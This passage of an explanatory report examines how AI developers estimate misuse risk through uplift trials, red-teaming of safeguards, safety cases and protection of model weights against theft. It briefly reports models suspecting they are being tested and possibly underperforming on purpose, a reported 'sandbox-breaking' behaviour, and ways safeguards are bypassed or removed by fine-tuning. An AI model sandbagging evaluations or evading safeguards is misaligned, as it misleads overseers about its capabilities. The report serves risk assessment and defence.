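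The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while a quantity has no such limit. The language models usually gave lower estimates than the experts for quantities and were more confident, especially about very capable AI. This is worrying when the models substitute for experts, and it makes the results less reliable for scenarios without a human study. Murray et al. advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

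*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) tries something similar for biological weapons. It breaks a language model's instructions into steps, predicts how likely each step is to work and multiplies those probabilities together. It then multiplies the product by the casualties expected from a successful attack, estimated from historical data. To get a yearly figure, it uses the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30.

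The final score depends heavily on that last choice. Most mass murderers have probably never considered a biological attack. If biological attacks made up 0.02 per cent of the 30, the share that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited for historical terrorism, the rate would be 0.006 a year and the final score would be 5,000 times lower. The score before this step is more useful, because readers can at least use it to compare the instructions that two models give.

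### Whether the numbers are only guesses

Many of these inputs are guesses, and multiplying them makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose the number of groups, the share who try, the chance of success and the loss per attack could each be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and the combined error on a logarithmic scale will grow with the square root of the number of inputs. With four inputs it doubles, so the result could be wrong by a factor of about 10², or 100, in either direction. An expected loss of 200 million dollars a year then has a plausible range of 2 million to 20 billion. Learning the number of groups to within a factor of two would reduce the error only to a factor of about 57.

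Insurers seem to share these doubts. According to the CSIS paper on insurance, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from policies. The paper finds that generative AI clearly fails three of the industry's nine tests of insurability, because insurers can't put a limit on the possible loss, don't know how often losses will occur and can't see how their customers use AI.

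A rough estimate may be enough for an assessor, who often needs to know only whether one option is better than another, while an insurer needs a figure accurate enough to make a profit.

An open-weight release that reaches all 200 groups carries 50 times the excess risk of trusted access for four. This ratio holds whatever the loss per attack or the share of groups that try, because those unknown figures are the same for both options and cancel out. The comparison could still be wrong if the four groups were much more dangerous than the others, but they would have to be about 50 times more dangerous to reverse it.

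A range can sometimes settle a decision too. Suppose a precaution costs 500,000 dollars a year and would prevent half of the excess risk. It pays for itself if the excess is more than 1 million dollars a year, so it is worth adopting unless the estimate of 180 million is more than 180 times too high. If the precaution cost 20 million, it would stop being worthwhile if the estimate were more than 4.5 times too high, and a range this wide couldn't rule that out. The assessor would then need better evidence, or would have to decide how cautious to be.

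Upper bounds are most useful when they are based on what a model can't do. According to a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, capability sets the upper limit of the threat. If the model gives no useful help with any step even when it doesn't refuse, it adds almost nothing to the chance of success, however many groups there are.

A lack of past attacks gives a weaker bound. Murray and his co-authors note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can have been. If a kind of attack hasn't happened in ten years, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below about 0.3 a year, since a higher rate would have produced at least one attack more than 95 times in 100. That rules out a rate of one attack a year, but not one a decade. Showing that the rate was below one a century would take about 300 years without an attack,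 and all of those years would have to resemble the present, which they can't if the models have only just appeared.

A numerical estimate also lets other people say exactly where they disagree. A critic who thinks 1,000 groups would try this attack can change that one input and see that the excess risk rises to 900 million dollars, which isn't possible with a developer's statement that the risk is "low". But a developer that chooses its own inputs can get almost any answer it likes from this formula, so it should publish the range and source of each input along with the result. If publishing those details would help an attacker, it should show them to an independent assessor instead.

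## Testing how much the model helps an attacker

In the running example, the model raises six criminals' chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Both figures are invented, and a developer that wants better ones has to test the model. The four main kinds of test are listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What a high score shows | What a low score shows | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
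| Knowledge questions | The model has information that an attacker would need | The model lacks the information, or the testers failed to draw it out | Whether a beginner would ask the right questions and could act on the answers |
| Simulated tasks | The model can complete a chain of steps in the simulation | The model gets stuck somewhere when it works alone | How it would do against real defences, or with a person helping |
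| Expert red teams | Specialists got valuable help from the model | These specialists got little help in the time they had | How the same people would have done without the model |
| Randomised trials | Access to the model improved the results of people like the participants | The model helped little, or the trial was too small to detect the help | How much it would help other kinds of attacker, or how much a later model would |

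### Knowledge questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, but biology novices who could consult a model scored 28 per cent.

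The novices used models from 2025, which probably explains some of the gap. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which reports the novice study, also found that models of that period often did better alone than with a novice using them. In a test, the model gets a well-written question, while a beginner has to work out what to ask and then recognise a wrong answer.

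Knowledge questions are most useful for clearing weak models, because a model that can't answer them is unlikely to guide anyone through the work. Once a model outscores the experts, the developer can't clear it this way and needs a more expensive test.

### Simulated tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulation that comes fairly close to a full threat scenario. The simulation is an imitation company network, known as a range, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI reported results from the range in spring 2026. Each attempt has a budget of tokens (short pieces of text), which limits how much the model can read and write.

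| Model | Budget per attempt | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million tokens | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million tokens | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million tokens | About 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million tokens | 22 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do on the range today.

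The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network because it has no active defenders, it lacks common defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

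In the running example, the range mostly tests the criminals' last step, reaching the systems that settle payments. Even a perfect score would therefore, by itself, raise their estimated chance of success only to 0.5 per cent. A low score wouldn't be entirely reassuring either, because a criminal who could do the one step the model can't might complete the rest with its help.

### Expert red teams

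In a red team, specialists play the attacker and test how much the model helps them. Anthropic ran a related exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026. Each team worked on one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect only bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Presumably these stand in for more dangerous work.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the document that reports its tests of a model. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and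 the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

The large time saving is only an estimate, because participants and graders had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model. People who have just relied on a tool may misjudge what they could do without it. The low feasibility scores are better evidence, though they come from a small number of teams with limited time.

### Randomised trials

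A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without the model, so researchers can measure the difference the model makes. Zhang and colleagues compared novices using models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved on a computer, although they assigned only some participants at random. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had at most half an hour per question.

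Models of about the same generation helped much less in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests.

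The five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

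This difference of one person is not statistically significant. Chance could easily have produced it, but could also have hidden a real benefit. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. Successes were much rarer than that, so they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

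Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that access to a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves some caution, and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit. But the result makes a tenfold uplift very unlikely for novices with those models. The benefit also did not multiply from one task to the next, since the estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32.

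The result could mean that beginners lack practical skill that no text can supply, or that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out which. It concentrates on one task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. According to the original records, 56 people with models chose correctly, and 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41 per cent.

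Bad advice therefore seems to explain part of the low uplift, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 people who began the task had chosen correctly, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite the bad advice may have been more able than the rest.

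No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by the end of November 2026. The best evidence on novices in a laboratory is therefore more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most biological tests focus on producing a pathogen, while the operational side of an attack is less well understood.

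A trial with undergraduates can't show how much a model would help researchers, who may be more worrying users than novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help making dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic didn't regard the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

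### How results become levels

Developers usually use test results to assign a level, which determines the safeguards. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Knowledge questions can contribute to the choice of level. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test among its CB-1 evaluations.

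Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. In November, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either.

The blogger thezvi agrees with that decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because the estimated time saved almost doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and outsiders can't tell whether another doubling would matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records an August change to the threshold for new weapons, which makes it harder to compare decisions made before and after it. Even if no single score captures the ability to replace an expert, Anthropic could describe in advance the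 combination of results that would lead it to declare CB-2 reached.

A developer can treat a capability level as reached without showing that the model has that capability. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Under this approach, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that a model is safe.

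The data from Hong's trial show how much this rule can matter. Suppose a level begins where a model doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes a doubling, so a developer that follows the rule must treat the level as reached. If the rule required proof that the model had reached the level, the developer would treat the model as below it on the same data.

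The "cannot rule out" rule also gives a developer that wants to avoid a level a reason to run a larger trial, because a small one gives a wide interval and makes the level harder to rule out. If the rule instead required proof that the model had reached the level, a small trial would work in the developer's favour. This seems a good reason to prefer the "cannot rule out" rule, especially since tests can easily understate how much a model would help a determined attacker.

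Taken literally, though, the rule would put every capable model at the highest level, because nobody can rule out a danger completely. That would burden legitimate users. The safeguards on Fable 5.2, for example, block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rule therefore needs a stated amount of uplift and a stated degree of confidence, such as 95 per cent.

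### Choices that change the answer

Testers have to choose a baseline. Suppose the six criminals have a 0.1 per cent chance of success with a search engine, 0.5 per cent with an older model and 0.8 per cent with an experienced hacker. If the new model gives them a 1 per cent chance, it multiplies their chance by 10, 2 or 1.25, depending on the baseline. The last figure is relevant only if the criminals could find and afford the hacker.

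METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used an older model as the baseline. The task, making an AI training program run faster, was unrelated to misuse. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. In a misuse test, gains like this could add up to risk creep, since three in a row would make people almost six times as fast. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) warns that in biology, variable data and the role of hands-on knowledge make it hard to set any credible baseline.

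Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. On AISI's range, a tenfold increase in the token budget raised Opus 4.6's average by more than half. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked AI agents what to do next at 20 decision points from real laboratory records. The best two agents met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed.

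LabBench is a start-up's own test, and each agent attempted each task only once. Even so, an assessor who saw only the 41 per cent figure might conclude that the models were of little use, even though an attacker with some training could supply the hint. Testers should put in at least as much effort as the most capable attacker in the scenario would. That is difficult if the attacker has months to experiment and the developer wants to release the model next week.

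The results also depend on which version of the model evaluators test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Testing Fable shows how much help the public can easily get. Tests without safeguards are a better basis for setting a capability level, because they show how much help someone could get by stealing the model or getting around its filters.

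Testing a model's ability and its safeguards together can make a capable model look weak. In part of their study, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero, so a model that refused to answer scored the same as one that didn't know the answer. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign.

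A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds their behaviour in real settings harder to predict as a result. In a misuse assessment, a model could deliberately perform below its ability and mislead testers into thinking it can't do the task. Suspicion alone doesn't show that this happened. Testers can check by comparing results on obvious tests with results on similar tasks taken from ordinary use.

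### GovAI on making assessments comparable

Two developers can make all these choices differently and both report their results as "uplift". *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, examines the problems this causes for regulators. Existing requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how to test for biological risks and what to tell the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models.

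GovAI finds that the Office can't easily compare developers' evaluations because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Most evaluations have also focused on standard public release and covered other arrangements, such as trusted access, less consistently. The Office also has limited information about how developers monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk before and after release.

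Failing to test the trusted-access version of a model leaves a serious gap. Vetted users get looser safeguards, so a developer that tests only the public version has no estimate of how much the trusted-access version would help an attacker. Vetting should keep most attackers out, but any who got through would get more help than the public version gives.

The report makes nine recommendations and identifies five priorities for developers:

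- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards work against biological misuse and how robust they are;
- link each capability threshold to named responses;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

A standard format would help most with comparing results, if it covered the choices behind them. It should state the baseline, the version of the model, who took part, how much effort the testers made and how uncertain the result is. Otherwise a regulator who read "no significant uplift" couldn't tell a trial like Hong's from one large enough to rule out a doubling. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, similarly asks developers to report on safeguards for each major form of access instead of once per model.

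Some of the October recommendations depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the code of practice. Meanwhile, the Office has commissioned its own biological tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop them in a consortium that includes GovAI and SaferAI. If the Office ran the same tests on every model, it could compare the results without waiting for developers to agree on a format. But the easiest tests to standardise are knowledge questions and simulated tasks, which cannot replace a new laboratory trial with people.

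## Testing whether the safeguards hold

The uplift tests estimate how much a model would help the six criminals if nothing stopped them from using it. A developer that sells access through an API uses several safeguards to stop them, so the assessor also has to estimate how many of the 200 similar groups would get past those safeguards. The best evidence comes from people who try hard to get past them, as in a mock attack on a nuclear plant.

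### Which layer stops which attacker

Developers usually combine several layers of protection because each has gaps. The table shows how each layer would affect the six criminals, who use paid accounts under false names, and which attackers it would miss.

| Layer | What it does | Effect on the six criminals | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | They lose time looking for requests that it will answer | Anyone who can retrain the model |
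| Filters | Separate programs check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | They can't ask openly for help with an attack, but may pass off some steps as ordinary security work | Users whom the developer exempts |
| Account checks | The developer verifies who its customers are | False names are harder to use, and losing an account costs more | Someone with a real identity and a clean record |
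| Monitoring and bans | Software and staff look for patterns of misuse and close accounts | The developer may notice a task that they have split into harmless-looking parts | An attacker who needs only a few answers |
| Protection against theft | The developer guards the parameters | None, unless they try to steal the model | An intelligence service, if the developer prepared only for criminals |

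An assessor can't simply multiply the failure rates of the layers. Suppose that, tested separately, filters stop 80 per cent of groups and monitoring catches half. Together they stop 90 per cent only if the groups that get past the filters are no better than others at avoiding the monitoring. If the same skill defeats both, the combined figure could stay close to 80 per cent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test safeguards individually to find weak components, and together to see how the whole system behaves.

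An effective safeguard can also be missing from one route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing filters on platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. In April 2026, Anthropic also learned that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's parameters. Testing only the public API would have missed both problems.

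Monitoring after release provides some evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stricter safeguards. That could be because the safeguards worked, because few criminals tried those models, or because the most skilled ones escaped notice.

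### What a failure rate does to the estimate

Without safeguards, the model in the running example adds 0.09 successful attacks a year. Now suppose that safeguards stop 90 per cent of assisted attempts, and that the groups they stop carry on without the model. Of the ten attempts each year, nine then have the baseline 0.1 per cent chance of success and one has a 1 per cent chance:

9 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.019 attacks a year

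We would expect 0.01 attacks anyway, so the excess is 0.009 attacks, or 18 million dollars a year. If the safeguards stop only 80 per cent of assisted attempts, the excess is 0.018 attacks, or 36 million dollars. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent doubles the added risk because twice as many groups get through.

To support the 90 per cent figure, the developer could pay testers to stage attacks. Suppose it runs 30 independent test attacks and none succeeds. If the safeguards really failed 10 per cent of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 10 per cent. One success in the 30 attacks would raise that limit to about 15 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 attacks without a success.

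Each test has to represent everything attackers would do, including trying again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of working and the attackers can make 20 independent attempts, they have an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A developer that blocks 90 per cent of harmful requests has therefore not shown that it stops 90 per cent of attackers.

Real attacks are also not independent, because people share methods that work. An average safeguard failure rate of 10 per cent could mean that one group in ten gets through every year, or that nobody gets through for nine years and everybody does in the tenth. Thirty test attacks in one of those nine years would all fail, and the developer would have no warning of the tenth. The testers may also think alike, and a developer learns much less from 30 attacks based on the same few ideas than from 30 independent ones.

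### The UK principles

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for organising this work:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards that the developer plans to use.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either doing the tests or checking the results.
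4. Plan regular reassessments, since attackers will find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The institute suggests turning a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent what the rule bans. In the running example, the requirement might be that six criminals with one competent programmer, a few hundred thousand dollars and six months can't get useful help breaking into a payments network. Testers could plan an exercise from that description.

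For the second step, the institute distinguishes system safeguards, which limit what someone with access can obtain, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out. It adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. A developer might list its filters and account checks but forget to say who will update them. The principles don't cover theft of the model, so a developer that follows all five steps still needs a separate security assessment.

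### Turning red-team effort into risk

Counting successful and failed attacks doesn't measure how hard the attackers had to work. A safeguard that takes them three months to defeat is much better than one that takes an afternoon, even if both eventually fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could measure this effort and use it to estimate risk.

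Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red team members then try to get the protected model to answer them, using any wording and starting with whichever requests seem easiest. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The results produce a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfill in a given time.

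Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Testers who would have lost an account keep it but have extra time added to their score. Another team estimates how long an attacker would take to get a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

Clymer and colleagues want testers to earn money for getting past the safeguards and to own no shares in the developer. The testers should also be more competent on average than the attackers they represent and have at least the same resources. The attackers in the paper are novices with less than $30,000, so a red team good enough to represent them might be too weak to represent the six criminals.

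The next step converts effort into delay. Let p(t) be an attacker's chance of success after t days of work. With the unprotected model, the attacker makes Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time needed to get those r requests past them. The two curves are then related by

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose the criminals could make two requests a day to the unprotected model, and the safeguards add half a day to each request. Making 180 requests would then take 180 days instead of 90, so the criminals would need six months to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after three.

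Whether the delay prevents an attack depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. The model therefore averages the chance of success over the time that different attackers invest:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how attackers' time is distributed. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model. (The paper's formula for the latter uses the unprotected model's curve, which looks like a slip, because safeguards could then never leave any positive uplift.)

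In the running example, suppose that half of the groups give up after three months and the other half after six. The chances of success given below are invented, and they average to the 0.1 and 1 per cent used so far.

| Time before giving up | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Six months | 0.15% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |

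With the protected model, six months of work gives a group the same 0.5 per cent chance of success as three months without safeguards. Three months of work gives the same chance as six weeks without safeguards, assumed here to be 0.1 per cent. Ten attempts a year, with an average chance of 0.3 per cent, give an expected 0.03 successful attacks a year, of which 0.02 are due to the model. The excess risk is 40 million dollars a year, about the same as if the safeguards had completely stopped 78 per cent of assisted attempts. If every group were willing to work for as long as it took, the same safeguards would only delay the attacks.

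### The argument built on the estimate

Clymer and colleagues present the estimate as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that the system is assumed unsafe until the safety case gives a convincing argument that it isn't.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that safeguards control the danger. Clymer and colleagues assume that the first argument is no longer available. Their case depends on five main claims:

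- The model could add serious risk only through the route that the developer studied.
- The tests underestimate the safeguards, if anything.
- The estimated risk stays below a chosen threshold, even looking a month ahead.
- The developer can bring the risk back down within a month if it starts to rise towards the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

If any of these claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows, so a critic knows what to check. Tests and simulations support some of the claims, but for several others the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". Experts also estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time attackers will spend. As with the earlier estimates of harm, measuring the safeguards carefully can't make up for a bad guess about how many people want to attack.

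The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed, and that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can choose cautious versions of them. They also state that the method suits slow attacks that need many requests. If a few answers were enough to cause great harm in a day or two, the developer would have no time to respond.

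### What older safety engineering would add

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers use the term but have neglected much of the method.

One criticism of AI safety cases is that they concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to ask before training which dangerous knowledge the model needs to learn, and to record the reasons for keeping or removing it.

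Feakins and colleagues also want developers to search systematically for hazards before making the argument. They criticise an earlier AI template for attaching evidence to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. The risk is "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made.

The criticism of timing is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, who want red teams to keep working after release and call a safety case an ongoing process. But they take the trained model as given, so their safety case can't show that the developer should have trained a different one. The criticism about unexplained evidence applies to them quite well, because a reader can't tell from "expert assessment" which facts convinced the experts or what would have changed their minds.

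Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a finished safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. Writing a good one used to be evidence of that understanding, but developers now work under time pressure and can have AI generate documents that look coherent. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding separately, for example by explaining the argument and predicting what would happen if part of it failed. They haven't yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

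There is also little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners consider them effective. For AI misuse, the clearest benefit of a safety case is probably that the developer has to connect its test results to a decision.

### When someone steals the model

Someone who steals the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and can retrain it to remove the refusals. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same parameters, as do their 5.2 successors, so it would not matter which of the two a thief took.

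Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. The research organisation RAND (2024) notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

In the running example, if a thief passed the file to all 200 groups, the excess risk would rise from 0.009 to 0.09 attacks a year. A 10 per cent yearly chance of such a theft would add about 0.008 attacks in the first year, nearly as much as the 0.009 that remains despite the safeguards. The developer couldn't withdraw the stolen copies, so the harm would continue in later years. If an intelligence service stole the model and didn't share it, the 200 groups would gain nothing, and the assessor would need a different scenario.

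### RAND's ladder of attackers

RAND's framework is the closest equivalent in AI to a design-basis threat. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters from its developer, including bribery and physical break-ins as well as hacking. It sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, then estimated how feasible each kind of attack was for each category. For one kind of software weakness, RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of success and the most capable state more than 80 per cent.

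Each of the five security levels describes the protection needed against the matching category of attacker. Levels 1, 3 and 5 show the range.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic, widely available security measures |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders | 262 controls, which RAND thinks a developer could introduce in six to 12 months |
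| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | Extreme isolation, for example in purpose-built data centres |

The details of level 3 come from RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build level 5 data centres now with proven technology. These centres would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency services rather than general use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements.

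RAND's ladder, like the NRC's rule, starts with the attacker and works out the defence from there. But the NRC also decides which attacker a plant must defeat. RAND offers its levels as guidelines and leaves that choice to others, so a developer can say it meets level 3 even if no one has decided that level 3 is enough.

The levels also cover only theft of a model's parameters. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes separate levels for the ideas behind a model, because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

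### Which levels developers meet now

The Financial Times has reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that neither company fully meets level 3.

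People outside the companies made these placements. Anthropic's own statement is less precise but similar. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic didn't think any other leading developer had reached the necessary standard either. According to the blog post on that report, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computer clusters.

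If the reports are right, the six criminals would probably fail to steal a model from either company, but a determined intelligence service might succeed. An assessor should therefore list theft by such a service as a credible attack that the developer can't yet defeat alone. Outsiders can't easily check how far the protections fall short. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers.

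### Safeguards for open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can use them as a thief would. RAND points out that protecting particular copies then has no value.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate an attack on its systems after the safeguards on closed models wrongly classified its work as hacking. This is a reasonable argument for publishing some models' weights, but it doesn't make the safeguards on those models harder to remove.

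Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only protections built into the weights can remain, and the evidence for them is discouraging so far. The Frontier Model Forum reports that training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's refusals. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but a small amount of further training may restore it.

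Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more promising, because the model never learns it. The Forum finds that this can reduce some dangerous abilities. But a model may infer missing facts from harmless ones, and a user can supply the missing material later. Much of the material also has good uses, so removing all of it would make the model worse at medicine or computer security.

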